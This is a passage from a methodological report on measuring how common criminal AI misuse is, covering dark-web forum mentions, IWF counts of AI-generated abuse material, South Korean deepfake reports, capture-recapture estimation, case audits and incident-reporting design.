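The same difficulty affects a study of Dread, a large discussion forum on the dark web. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud-related communities for 32 AI expressions. Between February 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments (0.30%) contained at least one. One hacking community accounted for 62% of these. AI expressions appeared in 1.04% of its posts and comments, compared with 0.14% in the other eight combined.

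The 0.30% measures mentions of AI tools, not the share of frauds that involve AI, because fraudsters may discuss ChatGPT without using it or use it every day without bringing it up. The search terms included product names such as ChatGPT and WormGPT but apparently not the word "AI" by itself, so "I got AI to write it" would not count. Other terms may have produced false matches. Gemini, for instance, is also a cryptocurrency exchange, although the researchers narrowed ambiguous terms and checked samples of the matches.

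Sundriyal and colleagues report that AI mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards, a 20-fold increase. Some of that was inevitable, because the most common term was ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before it existed. The later rate is also based on 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which would make the increase nearly 19-fold. A larger problem is that the comparison uses the number of mentions, not their share of all posts. Total activity in these communities ranged from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month, so part of the increase may come from forum growth.

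The researchers also suggest that AI reaches the practical side of fraud only after a long delay. The first mention of AI came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the community about banks, and 27 months after it in the one about money laundering. But these communities contain only eight mentions between them, and in a small community the first mention of almost anything is likely to come late by chance.

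### Do these sources contradict each other?

The sources count different things, and each misses different cases:

| Source | What it counts | How a case gets in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Banned accounts | Anthropic detects the account and has enough detail to analyse it | Rival services, open-weight models, innocent-looking requests |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected operations | Staff consider it notable or novel | Routine misuse |
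| Verizon's breach data | Confirmed breaches | Someone discovers the breach and a contributor handles it | AI use that leaves no trace |
| Hughes and colleagues | Forum threads | A member writes about AI on an open forum | Closed groups and people who keep quiet |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Posts and comments | A member uses one of the listed terms | AI use that nobody mentions by name |

Verizon's joint analysis with Anthropic and the Cambridge research on criminal forums agree more than their headlines suggest. The Claude users in the joint analysis mostly wanted help with familiar techniques, and the forum members mostly wanted help with ordinary coding. This is independent corroboration, unlike the agreement between Verizon and Anthropic, because the Cambridge researchers did not use Anthropic's data.

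The sources conflict most clearly over how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic's September report has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", while Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Both could be accurately describing what they saw. Suppose that 10,000 beginners try to hack with AI and 20 of them succeed. An AI company could fill a report with those 20 cases. A researcher who read about the experiences of 100 beginners chosen at random would have an 82% chance of finding no successes (0.998^100). The chance would be higher if successful hackers avoided talking about their success.

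Timing may also explain part of the difference. The main forum sample ends in December 2025, when the period covered by Anthropic's September report begins. Only the small update overlaps with the report's cases, and models improved quickly in 2026.

Both sides could also be biased towards their own conclusions. An AI company that describes a dangerous operation also shows how capable its models are and how well it polices them. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. But they describe their own paper as critical and write scathingly about AI hype, and this attitude may have influenced how they read ambiguous posts.

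The sources mostly describe different populations. The remaining disagreement is about how many beginners succeed, which neither Anthropic nor the Cambridge researchers counted. Anthropic's cases show that some people with limited skills can now run serious attacks, and the forums suggest that this was still unusual among ordinary members in the first half of 2026.

### What would tell them apart

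Tracing the same intrusions through several sources would help most. Responders could draw a random sample of breaches and give AI companies the times, network addresses and malware involved. The companies could then search their logs for matching activity. A large share of the sample should match if AI has become part of ordinary intrusions, but only a few should if threat reports describe exceptional cases. Some matches would probably lead to accounts the company had never flagged, which would also show how much its detectors miss.

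A low match rate would be harder to interpret, because the attackers might have used an open-weight model or one from a company that took no part. Police could cover some of that gap by examining the computers they seize from hackers and recording, for every case in a fixed period, whether the offender used AI in the crime. Those computers can contain traces of open-weight models that would not appear in any AI company's logs, though people who get caught may be less careful than those who don't.

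AI companies could also start studying random samples of accounts. A random sample of the accounts that Anthropic bans for cyber activity would show what share were developing malware, even if analysts had to label some "unclear". Sampling accounts that the company has not banned would give some idea of how many offenders it misses, though the sample would have to be very large if offenders are rare.

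Researchers could test whether AI helps beginners by following people who join a forum in different years and measuring how long they take to produce a working tool or make a first sale. If AI has lowered the skill barrier, recent joiners should do this faster, or more of them should manage it. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking the prices that criminals charge for AI-made nude images. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for one picture and $40 for 50. If safeguards make such images hard to produce, sellers should be able to keep charging for them. A collapse in prices would suggest that buyers can now make the images themselves. Falling demand would also lower prices, so researchers would need to track the number of buyers.

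## Ways of estimating prevalence from practitioner reports

Researchers can estimate prevalence from a count of recorded cases by measuring what share of real cases the count includes and what share of recorded cases are wrongly attributed to AI misuse. They can also try to avoid both measurements by studying only how the count changes.

### Trends in recorded cases

An organisation that always records 5% of cases will see its count double when the number of cases doubles, even if nobody knows that the figure is 5%. If the capture rate changes as well, the two changes multiply:

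growth in records = growth in real cases × growth in capture rate

Suppose misuse rises 1.5-fold, from 10,000 cases to 15,000, while the capture rate goes from 5% to 10%. The records then triple, from 500 to 1,500. (The equation leaves out false attributions, which can add growth of their own.)

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has reported one of the steepest increases in AI misuse. It found 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two a year earlier, according to The Japan Times. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives full-year totals of 13 for 2024 and 3,443 for 2025, a 265-fold increase.

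A capture rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much of this growth a rise in the rate can explain. If the IWF found at least 1% of such videos in 2024, its capture rate rose at most 100-fold, so the number of videos grew at least 2.6-fold. If it found at least 10%, the number grew at least 26-fold. But nobody knows the rate for 2024, and the count that year was only 13, so finding one more busy forum thread could have multiplied it.

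The Internet Watch Foundation says its total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also gives good reason to think much of the growth is real. Its analysts saw that offenders started using several open-source video generators as soon as developers released them in 2025.

The same organisation's figures show very different trends depending on the unit:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
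|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

The image counts and the combined total for 2024 come from subtracting the published figures. The fall in still images fits the analysts' impression that offenders were switching to video. None of the rows counts offenders or children, and one offender can produce hundreds of files.

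The low number of still images in 2025 also makes the latest increase look larger. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, close to the number in the table. The 2026 figure is 2.8 times the half-year average for 2025, but 1.8 times the half-year average for 2024.

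Dividing the number of AI cases by a related count can correct for some changes in how many cases practitioners find. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), reports that 3,443 of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025 were AI videos, or 5.4%. If the IWF hired more analysts, both numbers would rise and the share would stay about the same. But the share would still rise if analysts started searching specifically for AI material or got better at recognising it.

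Another check is to compare practitioner reports with a second count that depends on different people. Report Remove, a British service, lets children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That is 2.1 times the 2025 rate. CADE notes that some of the fakes may not involve AI.

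The IWF's analysts search for images, while Report Remove depends on children asking for help, so a rise in both is stronger evidence that prevalence has increased than a rise in only one. But the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, which was in the news in January 2026, could have prompted children to report more and analysts to search more.

### What a scandal did to South Korea's figures

In August 2024, South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August. The daily number of reports to police shows how far publicity can move a count:

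| Period | Reports of deepfake sex crimes per day |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 0.5 |
| 2024, before the crackdown | 1.85 |
| 28 August – 25 September 2024 | 12.66 |
| 7–13 September 2024 (part of the same period) | 17.57 |
| 18–25 October 2024 | 2.86 |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 4.3 |

The first rate comes from the 527 cases in The Star's *Six in 10 victims of deepfake sexual crimes are minors* (2024), and the next two come from The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The September peak and the October rate are in The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The last rate averages the 1,553 cases reported in Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) over a year.

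Reports probably rose because people who read about the chat rooms checked whether they were in them, and many reported images that had existed for months. Offenders can hardly have become more than nine times as active within about two weeks and then cut back by 84% in the next six. Police credited their arrests for the later fall, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Arrests may have deterred some offenders, but reports would also have fallen once victims had reported the older images. Sorting the cases by the date of the offence rather than the report would help separate these explanations.

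The earlier rise, from 0.5 to 1.85 a day, is better evidence of growth because it came before the August scandal. It may still partly reflect general news about deepfakes.

The rate of 4.3 a day for 2024–25 is 2.3 times the rate just before the crackdown, but the law had also changed by then. Previously, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). The new law also covered possessing and viewing one, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*, so some of the additional cases would not have been crimes before. From June 2025 police could also investigate undercover when the victim was an adult, according to ZUM News' *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. The totals cannot show how much of the 2.3-fold rise came from more deepfakes, more reporting,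 more policing or the wider law.

Another South Korean count rose much less. *Complaints on deepfake sex crimes surge in South Korea* (Ahn, 2024) reports that public complaint platforms received an average of 50 complaints a month about deepfake sex crimes from January to October 2024, up from 30 a month in 2023. The complaints included calls for stricter penalties and better education, so the count measures public concern as much as crime.

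An increase in recorded cases is good evidence that AI misuse has grown when the increase is far larger than any plausible change in the share of cases that get recorded. In South Korea, the share of cases reported probably changed several-fold within weeks. A doubling of recorded cases over a year in which AI misuse was constantly in the news is therefore weak evidence that misuse doubled.

### Fixed panels

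Doctors who track influenza keep the capture rate steadier by having the same group of clinics report every week how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms. Because the group stays the same, new clinics can't inflate the total, and the number of patients provides a denominator. Some clinics also take swabs so that a laboratory can find out what share of the patients with symptoms have influenza.

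A panel for AI misuse could consist of 200 secondary schools chosen at random. Each month, every school would report how many incidents involving sexual images it had dealt with and how many of those involved a pupil using AI. Schools with no incidents would report zero. Fraud teams at a fixed set of banks could report their cases in the same way. That would avoid jumps like the one in UK Finance's referrals, which came mainly from closer engagement with its members.

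A panel of 200 schools with 1,000 pupils each covers 200,000 pupils. If schools learn of one AI incident per 1,000 pupils a year, the panel will record about 200 a year. Chance alone would move that number between roughly 170 and 230, so a doubling would be obvious, but a 10% rise would be hard to tell from chance.

A panel's reports can still rise because victims become more willing to come forward. The South Korean scandal would have produced a surge in any panel's reports. Staff may also become better at spotting AI, partly because the monthly form reminds them to look for it. The organisers could measure this by regularly sending each site harmless images, some made with current AI tools, and checking how many of the AI-made ones staff identify. They should also select sites at random rather than rely on volunteers, since a school that volunteers may already be worried about deepfakes.

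With those precautions, a panel would be the best way to track trends in the kinds of misuse that practitioners can recognise, such as deepfakes of pupils. Researchers would learn little from it about AI-written scams, and they could calculate a total only if they also knew how many victims never told anyone.

### Overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can reveal something about the cases on neither. Suppose police in one region know of 200 people whom someone has targeted with AI-made sexual images, a helpline knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The police know about 30 of the helpline's 150 cases, or a fifth. If they also know about a fifth of all cases, their 200 cases imply a total of 1,000:

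N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. Biologists call the method capture–recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,300.

Binette and Steorts (2021) explain in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the calculation is valid only if being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. Victim services routinely break this assumption. If the helpline refers callers to the police and the overlap rises to 60, the estimate falls to 500, even though the number of cases has not changed. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) describe the same downward bias when being on one list makes a person more likely to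 be on the next.

Comparing helpline and police reports can overestimate prevalence when people call a helpline because they don't want to involve the police. Only 4% of the people who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline also went to the police, which at face value implies 25 times as many cases as the police know about. The true multiple would be lower if the helpline mostly attracts people who are avoiding the police.

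Some cases are also easier for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. Imagine 200 notorious cases, of which each organisation hears about 60%, and 800 quiet ones, of which each hears about 5%. Each list will have 160 cases, and 74 will be on both. The formula gives about 346 cases, when there are 1,000. Failing to match records of the same person makes the estimate too high. If ten of the 30 people on both lists in the original example gave different names, the overlap would seem to be 20 and the estimate would be 1,500.

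AI misuse is especially hard to estimate this way because the lists contain only cases that somebody labelled as AI. If neither the police nor the helpline can tell that 600 of 1,000 AI-made images are fakes, the method can at best estimate the other 400. A victim who wrongly blames AI may also report the case to both organisations, which puts the same mistake on both lists.

### The dispute over the UK's slavery estimate

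Researchers can allow for referrals if they have more than two lists. The UK government used this approach, called multiple systems estimation, to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014) started with 2,744 potential victims whom police, local authorities, charities, other government bodies or members of the public had identified in 2013. Silverman estimated that the total was between 10,000 and 13,000.

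With five lists, a statistical model can estimate how much being on one list raises or lowers a person's chance of being on another. Silverman found that people known to local authorities were more likely to be known to the police and to charities, and suggested referrals as a possible reason. But only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, so the estimate of unseen cases depended on few overlaps.

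Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, showed how much it also depended on the choice of model. The original model allowed for links between six of the ten pairs of lists, which a statistical procedure had selected. Whitehead and colleagues tried other reasonable models on the same data:

| Links the model allows | Estimated victims | 95% range |
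|---|---|---|
| Between selected pairs of lists (original) | 11,313 | 9,889–13,063 |
| Between all pairs | 11,233 | 6,155–20,761 |
| Between most pairs, and among some groups of three | 5,552 | 4,407–7,485 |

A link among three lists means that the connection between two of them is stronger or weaker for people on the third. For example, a charity might refer people to the police mainly when a local authority is already involved. The range in the last row does not overlap with the original range. Whitehead and colleagues saw no real basis for preferring either model.

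They also ran the original procedure on 10,000 artificial data sets with known answers. Its 95% ranges contained the right answer only 39% of the time, rather than the expected 95% or so. The procedure used the same data to choose the model and to calculate the range, so the range didn't account for uncertainty in the choice of model.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to the critics' answer, *Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), Vincent and colleagues objected that the test should have used artificial data in which the links missing from the original model really were absent. They also argued that the criticism would rule out statistical modelling in general. Whitehead and colleagues answered that a sound method should work whether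 or not those links exist. They accepted that newer techniques gave ranges that better reflected the uncertainty, such as 9,300 to 14,300 for the UK data, but said that these techniques still ignored links among three lists.

Silverman (2019) revisited the estimate in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, acknowledging that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers and developing a new version of the method that produced stable results on the data sets tested. Stable results can still be inaccurate, however. Binette and Steorts point out that every such estimate needs an assumption connecting the people on the lists to the people on none, and that the data cannot test this assumption.

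In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, citing problems with both the data and the model. But reviewers writing in Policing Insight still rank it among the best available methods and say that the UK needs a new estimate.

The critics seem to be right that the data do not support a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000, although they do show that there were probably thousands of unidentified victims. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two or three would be an improvement for AI misuse, since the multipliers for unreported fraud differ by far more than that.

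The method is most promising for sexual deepfakes, because schools, helplines and police often learn of them separately, and researchers could match the images by their hashes without exchanging victims' names. It is much less promising for fraud, because banks pass cases to the police in bulk.

Routine use could also undermine the method, which needs independent lists. Whitehead and colleagues warn that agencies comparing their lists would naturally start to collaborate, which would end that independence. In April 2025 South Korea opened a national centre to coordinate reporting, counselling and image removal across 17 provinces, according to Monash Lens. This should help victims, but it will make separate lists harder to find.

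Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking changes over time with the number of identified victims, adjusted for known changes in detection. The South Korean deepfake figures show how large those adjustments may have to be.

### Checking a survey against agency records

Researchers can make two lists nearly independent by creating one themselves. Silverman notes that after the UK's 2011 census, statisticians ran a separate survey and used the overlap to estimate how many people the census had missed. A random survey of victims could do the same for police records.

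Suppose a survey of 20,000 adults finds 100 victims of AI-enabled fraud, and all of them allow researchers to search police files for their cases. The researchers find 15 of the cases, and six of those files mention AI. In the earlier formula, r is 15%, d is 40% and the capture rate is 6%.

The survey alone would give a prevalence of 0.5%. The records add an estimate of the capture rate, which researchers could apply to police counts until the next survey. They also show at which stages cases go uncounted. In this example, doubling the share of victims who go to the police would raise the capture rate about as much as doubling the share of cases in which officers record AI, but training officers is probably easier.

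The main problem is the small number of matches. With six matches out of 100, the 95% range for the capture rate runs from about 2% to 13%. If the police had 600 correct records, the estimated total could be from 4,800 to 27,000. Narrowing that range would take a much larger survey, which could also include extra people from the groups that offenders target most.

False positives in the survey would make the capture rate look too low, just as they do with reporting rates. People who went to the police may be more willing to let researchers check, which would make the rate look too high. Teenagers may need permission for the check from parents who do not know what happened.

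Researchers can also pick people from the files who reported a crime, interview them, and see whether they mention it. When American survey designers tried this in San Jose, California, in the early 1970s, the interviews missed about a quarter of the crimes overall and most of the assaults by relatives. A similar test with victims of sexual deepfakes would show how many don't mention what happened to them in an ordinary survey.

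Linking surveys to records is the most direct way to measure how many victims never reach an agency. It is expensive, and for now it looks practical for fraud against adults but much harder for image abuse among children.

### Re-examining closed cases

An audit covers the cases that reached an agency. Experts take a random sample of closed files and decide, from all the evidence in each, whether the offender used AI. They should sample both files that staff labelled as AI cases and files that staff did not.

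Suppose a police force has closed 10,000 fraud cases and labelled 200 of them as involving AI:

- experts re-examine 100 of the 200 labelled cases and confirm 80, which implies 160 correct labels;
- they re-examine 500 of the other 9,800 and find that 15 involved AI, which implies 294 missed cases.

The true number is therefore about 454, or 4.5% of the caseload, instead of the 2% that staff labelled. Sampling error in the second sample alone gives a range of roughly 330 to 640. The audit also shows that 80% of the labels were correct and that staff labelled only about 35% of the AI cases. If a linked survey showed that a tenth of victims report to this force, the 454 cases in its files would imply about 4,500 in the population.

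Experts cannot find evidence that is not in the file. If they find AI in 15 of the 500 unlabelled cases, rule it out in 285 and cannot decide about 200, the share involving AI is between 3% and 43%. A range this wide is quite likely for frauds that consist of a few short emails. Publishing the range would be more honest than counting every unclear case as not involving AI.

Two experts should judge each file separately, without knowing how staff labelled the case. Including some cases with known answers would reveal the experts' error rates, which analysts could use in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Complicated investigations stay open longer, so last year's closed cases will contain too many simple ones.

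Amazon's review of its tipline reports and NCMEC's relabelling of files were partial audits, although neither was designed to produce an estimate from a random sample. Both changed the original count by a factor of more than ten. We would probably learn more from auditing a few hundred FBI complaints labelled "AI Related", and a larger sample of the rest, than from another year of totals. Such an audit needs no new law and no contact with victims, so agencies should try this method first. The main obstacle is that some police forces cannot produce a complete list of their cases to sample from.

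### A form that records what AI did

Audits would be easier if staff wrote down the relevant facts when they first handled a case. A single box marked "AI" cannot do this. A better form would ask:

- **What did AI do?** It may have made an image, cloned a voice, written a message or carried out an intrusion. "The fraudster advertised an AI trading bot" should be a separate answer.
- **Was it used in this case?** Knowing that a ransomware gang has used a chatbot before should not turn all of its attacks into AI cases.
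- **How do you know?** The options could include chat logs, files on a suspect's computer and a victim's impression.
- **How did the case arrive?** Recording referrals would let researchers allow for them when comparing lists.
- **When did it happen?** The date of the offence would show whether a surge in reports consists of old cases.

The form also needs separate answers for "no sign of AI", "unclear" and "nobody checked". On most existing forms, all three appear as an empty box. Busy staff will skip a long questionnaire, so it may be best to require only the first three answers and collect the rest automatically from the case file.

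### Mandatory reporting

A good form still produces a biased count if organisations choose whether to fill it in. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven design choices. They were interested in safety and accountability more than in prevalence. The last column applies their framework to estimation:

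| Design choice | Options | What would help to estimate prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, since fear of penalties discourages reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Victims, users, companies, employees, governments and others | A fixed group of organisations, including those with no cases, reporting to a body that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, with deliberate misuse marked separately from malfunctions |
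| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Separate counts of failed attempts and completed harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that staff can remove duplicates and match lists |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | An audit of a random sample |

Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so that pilots and others can report mistakes in confidence to an agency that cannot punish them. The system is excellent for discovering hazards, but NASA warns users that the number of reports does not show how common a problem is, because nobody has to submit one. Compulsory reporting would fix this only if people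 did not respond by hiding their mistakes.

Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. The Chinese, European and Californian rules mainly require reports from AI companies, which often do not know whether a user's request led to a crime. Schools, banks and police forces are more likely to know, but these rules do not require them to report. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also provides for a public hotline, but its mandatory reports cover only critical safety incidents at frontier developers, so an ordinary voice-cloning scam would not appear in them.

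Any new mandate will also interrupt the trend in reports, as the US requirement for platforms to report child sex trafficking did. An agency that introduces a new form or duty can measure part of the jump by running the old system alongside the new one for a year. If the old system records 500 cases and the new one records 2,000 over the same 12 months, analysts can attribute the fourfold difference to the method and compare later years only with the new figure.
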